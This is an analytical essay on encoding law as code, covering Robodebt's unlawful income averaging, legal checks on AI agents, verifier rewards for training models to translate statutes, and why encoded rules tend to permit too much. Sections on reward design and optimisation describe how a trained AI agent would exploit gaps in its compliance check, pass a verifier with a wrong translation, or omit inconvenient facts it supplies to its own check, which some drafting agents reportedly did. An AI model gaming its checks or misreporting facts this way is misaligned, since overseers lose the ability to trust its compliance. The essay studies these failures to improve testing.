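Agencies have deliberately picked mostly calculations and eligibility rules. The New Zealand team recommended encoding provisions that involve a calculation, a repeated process or a decision based on factual information. Digital NSW describes translating "prescriptive rules", although the explanatory note to New South Wales' *Community Gaming Regulation 2020* (2020) also mentions fairness requirements. Falamaki and Kazi list "Law, equity, judgements" among the things their project does not do. Catala's user guide advises caution about automating anything except tax and social benefits.

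This is a sensible way to choose a first project, but it makes the programmes weak evidence about absolute rights or standards such as "appropriate" security, because they hardly attempted either. They are somewhat better evidence about roles. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) describes a proposal that would have led to a tougher test. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes wanted drafters to write an internet filtering law in code, although filtering affects free expression and they warned that enacting laws as code would put New Zealand's constitutional arrangements at risk.

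Even when a statute gives a formula, it can leave decisions to whoever programs it, and these decisions affect what people are paid. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* draws on a reconstruction of the benefit calculation, made without access to the official source code, and on interviews with the civil servants who write the housing rules. It identifies three types of small programming choice that had gone unnoticed.

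### Robodebt

Falamaki and Kazi also listed "RoboDebt" among the things they were not doing. The Australian government ran this automated scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Under Australian social security law, a person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, usually for a whole year. When a total did not match the income she had declared, the system prompted her to explain the difference. If she did not provide details, the system divided the total evenly across the period of employment, treated the average as her actual income in every fortnight, and calculated a debt from it.

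In an invented case with simplified rates, Leah has a casual job and earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, when she claims nothing. In the second half she gets no shifts and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her employer reports $13,000 for the full year, which averages $500 a fortnight.

| Leah's 13 fortnights on benefit | Income counted | Benefit due per fortnight | Total due |
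|---|---|---|---|
| Under the statute | $0 | $600 | $7,800 |
| With averaging | $500 | $400 | $5,200 |

The government correctly paid Leah $7,800, but the system demands $2,600 back. If f(x) is the benefit for a fortnight with income x, the law requires adding up f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on for the fortnights she claimed. Robodebt instead used her average fortnightly income as x every time. The two methods are guaranteed to give the same total only when a person earns the same amount each fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

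As a rule tree, the scheme looked roughly like this:

```
debt_owed
   ALL of:   average_above_declared_income
   UNLESS:   fortnightly_records_supplied
```

The exception works by negation as failure, so a citizen's failure to reply counted against her. She had to find payslips, possibly several years old, to disprove a debt that the government had never established. The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the legislation did not permit this kind of averaging. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised this way against Deanna Amato, a former student, had no valid basis.

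When the same court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

The rule was over-permissive towards the state and over-restrictive towards the citizen, because it allowed officials to demand money they had no right to and denied her a benefit that the law gave her. The statute was clear enough on the main point, and the calculation over 26 fortnights could be written in almost any programming language. Officials had replaced the legal test with one that suited the data they had. A faithful encoding would have required Leah's income for each fortnight and returned no debt without it.

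### Checking what an AI agent does

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Robodebt inquiry as an example of the harm that automated decisions can cause without adequate legal control. The paper is about AI agents, which act without a person approving each step. It proposes a registry that would link each agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Software would check the agent's acts against machine-readable contracts and the legislation in force at the time, and the agent's authority could be revoked.

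Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation of this design among the open questions. Some of the technical controls they discuss exist. For instance, Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform confines each agent to an isolated environment. This limits the files and networks an agent can reach, whereas the proposed system would check whether the agent has legal authority to use them.

Wiles built a small legal check for an imaginary robot guard dog, Fluffy. Fluffy's contract requires it to stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night and to stay within 200 metres of the home, and allows it to use a taser. Wiles wrote each term as a rule that returns an obligation, a permission or a violation, which the robot's control system could use to choose an action. In five test scenarios, the rules gave the results he intended.

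The demonstration leaves out the difficult parts. The taser rule returns a permission whenever its input is "true", so something else has to decide when force is acceptable. MediShip's rule likewise received the result of its balancing test as a fact. Neither the contract nor the code makes an exception for the owner, so Fluffy must stop her when she comes home late. Wiles acknowledges that his system cannot resolve conflicts between duties or make the robot obey. The data-access system of van Binsbergen and colleagues is closer to practical use, but it checks requests for data rather than everything an agent might do.

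### Using verified law to train a model

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald propose using encoded law earlier, while a model is still learning to translate statutes. The model would write several translations of a provision in an extended version of Catala. An ordinary program, the verifier, would then score each one:

- full marks if the code is well formed and passes a set of legal test cases;
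- partial marks if it is well formed but fails the checks on its results;
- nothing if it is not well formed.

Training would make the model more likely to write translations like those that scored above the group's average. Heydari and Leowald argue that other reward systems are easier to exploit because they rely on a person or a second model to judge the output. They call their reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because the verifier rewards only what it can certify.

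Parts of the system exist, including Catala and the solvers. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote Catala code for French tax law that was syntactically valid 88.8 per cent of the time, but this does not show that the code was legally correct. They have not tested the complete system against other legal AI, and they accept that the verifier would confirm a wrong conclusion if the rules were wrong.

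That concession undermines the claim about gaming, as their own example of German deadlines illustrates. If a deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, the law moves it to the next working day. The verifier proves that the final deadline is never earlier than the triggering event or the unadjusted date. A translation that ignores one region's public holidays satisfies both conditions because it leaves those deadlines unchanged. It receives a full score unless a test case falls on such a holiday.

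The training procedure could then preserve the mistake. It discards groups in which every translation passes, since they offer nothing to learn from, and sends experts mainly the groups with mixed or uncertain results. Neither step would catch an error that no test covers. Later models could also learn the error, because the verified translations are meant to be used as their training data.

### Why optimisation makes a gap worse

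A small gap in an encoding may do little harm if people seldom come across it, but an AI model may attempt a task thousands of times during training. Suppose a check on an AI agent wrongly allows one in every 1,000 ways of doing the task. If each attempt is an independent random choice among those ways, the chance of using the gap at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.1 per cent for a single attempt, 63 per cent after 1,000 and more than 99 per cent after 5,000.

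If the unlawful method also earns a higher reward, training will favour it from then on. The agent learns to find the most rewarding action that the encoding allows. If the law forbids that action, a perfect optimiser will still choose it every time, however rare such actions are. The encoding's error rate on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how often a trained agent will break the law.

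SteelForm's rule shows how this could happen. An agent rewarded for predicting which workers will be absent would probably make better predictions with anxiety scores and medication records. The rule allows their use because it does not distinguish the HR department from the medical provider. A human manager might hesitate before opening those files, but the agent has a reason to open them, and its check returns "allowed".

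An agent that supplies the facts for its own check can also pass it by leaving out an inconvenient fact. Some drafting agents omitted such facts in the GDPR experiment. Independent records of what the agent did would make such omissions harder.

Wiles recommends treating anything the rules do not expressly permit as unauthorised. An agent then cannot exploit a situation the drafter forgot, because no permission covers it. This default would not have helped at SteelForm, where the drafter wrote a permission that was too broad.

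## Why the errors tend to permit too much

Nguyen and colleagues report that generated encodings of difficult legal structures tend to allow conduct that the law forbids. This tendency may come from the language models, but it may also come from how a rule treats missing information. Comparing two ways of writing the same norm separates these explanations.

### One norm in two forms

Suppose hospital staff may open a patient's record only if they are treating the patient and are on duty, except in an emergency. A drafter could write this as a prohibition:

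```
opening_forbidden
   ANY of:   not_treating
             off_duty
   UNLESS:   emergency
```

Or she could write it as a permission:

```
opening_allowed
   ANY of:   normal_access
             emergency

normal_access
   ALL of:   treating
             on_duty
```

If the facts are complete, both versions allow access in exactly the same cases:

access = emergency ∨ (treating ∧ on duty)

The table shows what happens when something goes wrong. Ruth is a nurse who wants to open a record.

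| Mistake | Written as "forbidden if" | Written as "allowed only if" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact: nobody records whether Ruth is treating the patient | lets her in, which is too permissive if she isn't | keeps her out, which is too restrictive if she is |
| Missing fact: nobody records that there is an emergency | too restrictive | too restrictive |
| Missing condition: the drafter omits the requirement to be on duty | too permissive | too permissive |
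| Missing exception: the drafter omits emergencies | too restrictive | too restrictive |
| Over-broad exception: the drafter counts all work in the emergency department as an emergency | too permissive | too permissive |

The difference in the top row comes from the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact nobody has entered as false. With no facts entered, the prohibition lets anyone open any record because `not_treating`, which would block access, is false. The permission lets nobody open one because `treating`, which would allow access, is also false. Leaving out an emergency has the same effect in both versions because both use the same atom for it.

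The other three mistakes change the content of the norm, so the form makes no difference. Omitting a requirement always lets more people in, while omitting an excuse always keeps more out.

A prohibition does not have to fail permissively. The drafter can make the ban depend only on the act itself and put every justification under UNLESS:

```
opening_forbidden
   ALL of:   opens_record
   UNLESS:   normal_access
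             emergency
```

Ruth now has to establish that she is treating the patient, as she does in the permission version. Whether the error permits too much or too little therefore depends on whether somebody has to enter the facts that count against the conduct or the facts that count in its favour.

Some legal rules forbid conduct unless a condition is met, and others allow it unless a ban applies. Article 6(1) of the GDPR makes processing lawful only if a ground applies, so an encoding that follows its wording treats processing as unlawful when facts are missing. Article 5 of the AI Act lists banned practices, so an encoding that follows its wording allows a system if nobody has recorded what that system infers about people. A translator who worked equally carefully on both would make errors in opposite directions.

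### Weak and strong permission

Governatori and colleagues explain that, for logicians, an act has weak permission if the rules do not forbid it and strong permission if a rule expressly allows it. Ruth has weak permission under the prohibition version of the hospital rule and strong permission under the permission version.

Weak permission can arise by accident. In one example, a rule forbids vehicles from entering a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If the drafter forgets to rank these rules, the logic proves neither duty when both apply. Entering and staying outside are then both weakly permitted, so an ambulance driver who had a duty to enter is free to choose.

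The missing ban in the experiment by Horner and colleagues had a similar effect. Without that ban, companies had weak permission to close every complaint, so the model's four strong permissions made no practical difference.

Governatori and colleagues' encoding of the Australian ban on unlicensed credit business avoids this:

```
r1:                   ⇒  [O] not credit_activity
r2:   credit_licence  ⇒  [P] credit_activity
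```

Here r2 ranks above r1. Because r1 has no conditions, a missing fact cannot switch it off. If a lender's licence is not in the file, the program treats the lender as unlicensed.

The right kind of permission depends on the law being encoded. Weak permission suits criminal law, which mostly leaves people free to do what it does not forbid. But a licensing scheme or Article 6(1) of the GDPR requires a positive justification. If an encoding of either relies on weak permission, it will allow too much whenever the translator misses a ban.

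### Sorting the reported errors

The table sorts six reported errors in two ways. The middle column uses the labels from earlier sections, under which an encoding that denies someone a right is over-restrictive. The last column is based only on what the company may do.

| Error | Usual label | Judged by the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| SteelForm: the medical provider's exception also covers the HR department | over-permissive | over-permissive |
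| MediShip: the facts assume the result of the balancing test | over-permissive | over-permissive |
| Telecoms complaints: the ban on closing them is missing | over-permissive | over-permissive |
| StrideSync: an identity check becomes a condition of the portability right | over-restrictive | over-permissive |
| Gym contract: the consumer must satisfy two conditions where one is enough | over-restrictive | over-permissive |
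| Article 6: "vital interests" covers only life and physical integrity | over-restrictive, if the reviewers' wider reading is right | over-restrictive, on the same reading |

The gym case, from Vernie and Grabmair, shows why the columns differ. Kimi K2.5's tree classified an unfair clause as fair, which takes away a protection the law gives Maria and lets the gym rely on a clause that should not bind her. Both descriptions of the error are accurate, but they lead to opposite labels.

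The six errors divide evenly under the usual labels, but five are permissive when judged by the company's conduct. The choice of standard matters especially for the GDPR, because much of it restrains companies to protect individuals. A reviewer who thinks mainly about companies will therefore see most lost protections as permissive.

Nguyen and colleagues instead call SteelForm's error a "false positive" and StrideSync's a "false negative", based on whether the program wrongly answered yes or no. In both cases, "yes" means that something is lawful or that a right exists. But if a rule concludes "prohibited", a false positive is over-restrictive. Counting permissive errors from these labels would therefore also require a record of what "yes" meant in each sample.

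### Whether anyone has counted

Researchers chose these six errors as illustrations, so the errors cannot establish a tendency. Nguyen and colleagues did not report how many errors went in each direction. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* notes that an encoding can narrow or broaden a rule, but does not attempt a complete classification. Horner and colleagues use a single question to ask whether a rule has too many, too few or the wrong conditions, so their scores do not separate these faults.

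Graus recorded only whether a generated model gave the same outcome as the reference. His data could also show whether many of the errors were too strict or too permissive, because many of the outcomes have a natural order, from least to most strict: the rules do not apply, general rules apply, the company must notify the authorities, or it needs a permit. For example, a generated model is too permissive if it returns "notify" where the reference returns "permit required". Graus has published the models and code, so somebody could count the errors in each direction without writing new encodings.

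Until somebody does, the tendency of generated legal rules to permit too much is reported but not measured.

The nearest measurements come from access control, the rules that determine who may open which files. These resemble the hospital example, and organisations often write them in ordinary language before a specialist turns them into code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave a language model such statements with one simple prompt. They found these errors:

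- in 62.5 per cent of policies that denied access, the code did not contain a correct denial;
- in 60 per cent of policies limited by ownership, such as access to one's own files, the code omitted that limit;
- in 44 per cent of policies limited by status, the code omitted the status condition.

The errors closely resemble those in legal encodings. Some policies were missing their ban, as the rule on complaints was. In others, "the assigned nurse" became any nurse, much as SteelForm's exception for the medical provider came to cover HR as well.

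The percentages probably rest on very few cases, since they are consistent with groups of only eight, five and nine policies, although the whole test had 372. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also list only failures that can give too much access. Their figures show that permissive errors were common with a simple prompt, but not that they were more common than restrictive ones.

A more elaborate system produced a different mix of errors. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) had a model fill in a fixed form for each sentence, recording who may do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program then wrote the rules from these forms. Of 714 sentences, 31 came out wrong. In 18, the model missed a permission or duty and recorded only that one thing was part of another, which gives nobody extra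 access. It dropped a condition in only four. The other nine errors were mostly duties with the wrong trigger.

Models do not seem to be lenient in general either. *PatRe* (2026) tested them as patent examiners, applying the statute directly instead of encoding it, and they often reported defects in valid applications. For the requirement that an invention not be obvious, the rate of falsely reported violations was 47.6 per cent and the rate of missed violations was 7.6 per cent. For the requirement that its description be definite, the rates were 60.0 and 19.9 per cent. An examiner's job is to look for defects, which may explain the strictness. *PatRe* reports the two kinds of error separately, and a study of encodings would need to do the same.

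The three causes that Nguyen and colleagues identify for over-permissiveness are consistent with the logic of the two forms. If no atom represents an absence, no fact can trigger a breach by omission. If the facts already contain the result of a balancing test, a condition that might have failed is satisfied. If an encoding merges two actors, a permission for one extends to both.

Merging actors in a prohibition would make the encoding forbid too much. If a law banned only insurers from using genetic data, an encoding that didn't distinguish insurers from hospitals would ban hospitals too. The GDPR allows most processing through permissions with conditions attached, so simplifying it will often permit too much. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing generated encodings of permissions with those of bans.

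### What the remedies cost

Forbidding by default protects against missing facts and missing bans, but it has a drawback, part of which Habib and colleagues measured. They loaded their rules into the Policy Machine, a program from the US standards agency NIST. The program cannot check conditions such as whether registration has closed, so at first they exported each conditional permission without its condition. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7 per cent) gave more access than the text allowed. The Policy Machine's rule language caused this problem, since the model's form had a place for conditions.

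The researchers then made a strict version that left out all conditional permissions, leaving another program to check them. Of 390 test requests, the strict version refused 23 that the earlier version had granted. Some of those refusals would be correct and others wrong, depending on whether the condition was met. The researchers built the requests from the rules, so the figure does not measure how often a working hospital or university would refuse requests.

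Both versions kept conditional bans in force all the time. Habib and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets students register but bans them from doing so after registration closes. In the Policy Machine, a ban overrides a permission, so without its condition this ban would stop students from ever registering.

False refusals can do serious harm, as Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, point out for health care. Suppose that when a fact is missing, a request is unlawful with probability p. Let A be the harm from wrongly allowing it and R the harm from wrongly refusing it. Refusing is better on average if

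p × A > (1 − p) × R

If one in 20 such requests is unlawful, refusing is worthwhile only when a wrongful disclosure is more than 19 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. That may be true for a stranger's psychiatric file, but not for an unconscious patient's allergies. A drafter can use this comparison only where the law doesn't already set the default.

A default also cannot correct a permission that is too broad. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that should let developers read `project-data/*` but writes `project-*`, which covers every folder whose name starts with `project-`. A request to read any of those folders matches an express permission, so the default never applies.

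A drafter can decide separately for each atom who loses if nobody proves it, instead of using one default for all of them. Ruth would have to establish that she is treating the patient, because she wants access and can easily show it. A regulator who accuses PulsePath of hiding a leak would have to establish that the leak happened, and PulsePath would then have to show that it sent a notice. PROLEG was designed for this kind of reasoning. This approach requires legal research on every atom, since a statute often does not say who must prove what, and the answer may differ between a regulator's decision and a criminal trial. Robodebt showed that assigning the burden of proof wrongly can be worse than not assigning it at all.

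Recording absences as facts helps with duties that people breach by doing nothing. If an official searches the register and finds no notice from PulsePath, they can enter `no_notice_found` with the date of the search. The program can then distinguish a checked absence from a gap in the file. However, somebody has to do the search, and the entry is only as reliable as the register. Requiring such entries for every exception would recreate the problem with the generated Article 9 rule, in which one unmentioned exception out of eight was enough to switch off a ban.

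Evaluating each actor and purpose separately would have prevented SteelForm's error. Van Binsbergen and colleagues designed a system that works this way, looking for an argument that a particular act of processing is lawful. But five organisations, six purposes and ten kinds of data already make 300 combinations to check. A computer can evaluate these in moments, but people have to supply the facts. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also acknowledge that their results are only as sound as their interpretation of the GDPR, which may be wrong or incomplete.

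### Testing with forbidden cases

Tests that contain only lawful conduct cannot detect an over-permissive encoding, because a program that allows everything would pass them all, and tests that contain only forbidden conduct cannot detect an over-restrictive one, because a program that refuses everything would pass. A tester needs both kinds, and the most useful forbidden cases are close to lawful ones. For SteelForm, one test would have the medical provider request the anxiety scores to assess fitness for work, and another would have HR request the same scores to plan staffing.

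Forbidden cases deserve particular attention because ordinary use is less likely to reveal permissive errors. A nurse who is wrongly refused access will probably complain, but if the system wrongly lets HR read workers' anxiety scores, the workers may never find out.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted a policy as correct only if it passed both kinds of test and two checks on the code. The simple prompt met this standard for 15.3 per cent of statements. Their full system, which split each statement into parts, denied access by default and repaired some errors automatically, met it for 50.3 per cent. The full system produced correct denials for 87.5 per cent of the policies that needed them, so some permissive errors probably remained, although Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say their safeguards eliminated them.

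Writing the tests takes expert time, and a model can do some of this work. Mostofa and colleagues had one group of models write access rules from the code and documents of 228 software projects, and different models write test requests, each with the expected answer, "allow" or "deny". People reviewed 390 of these tests and judged between 91.5 and 96.9 per cent correct, depending on the group. The researchers warn that the rules and the tests may still share errors, because both come from the same evidence. A misleading comment in the code could produce a wrong rule and a test that confirms it. For a statute, a lawyer would also have to decide the right answer, and standards such as "appropriate" security may not provide one.

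Habib and colleagues used a check that takes less work: it translates each rule back into English and asks a model whether the original sentence states it. The check flagged 10.5 per cent of the sentences, about 75, for a person to review, and found 26 of the 31 errors. Tests that examine only the structure of the rules do much worse. In an earlier experiment, the researchers deliberately broadened permissions, for instance from a patient's identification number to her whole record, and such tests caught just 9.2 per cent of the changes. However, the back-translation check compares a rule only with its original sentence and the two before it, so it would not detect a ban elsewhere in a statute that the model had failed to translate.

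### What a proof can establish

Machine-checked proofs can rule out some errors. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, including those nobody thought to test. But it shows only that the code meets a specification, and when the code encodes a statute, the specification is itself an interpretation of the law.

The Policy Machine gave the expected answer to all 390 of Habib and colleagues' requests. As they also point out, this shows that the program enforced the rules as written, not that the rules were right.

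A lawyer can narrow this gap by specifying results that the law rules out. For SteelForm, she might require that HR never receive anxiety scores without the worker's explicit consent or another exception that covers HR. A solver could then search every combination of facts for a violation. This would have exposed the original error only if she had thought to distinguish HR from the medical provider. If her specification had treated the health programme as a single unit, as the generated rules did, the proof would have succeeded and HR would still have received the scores.
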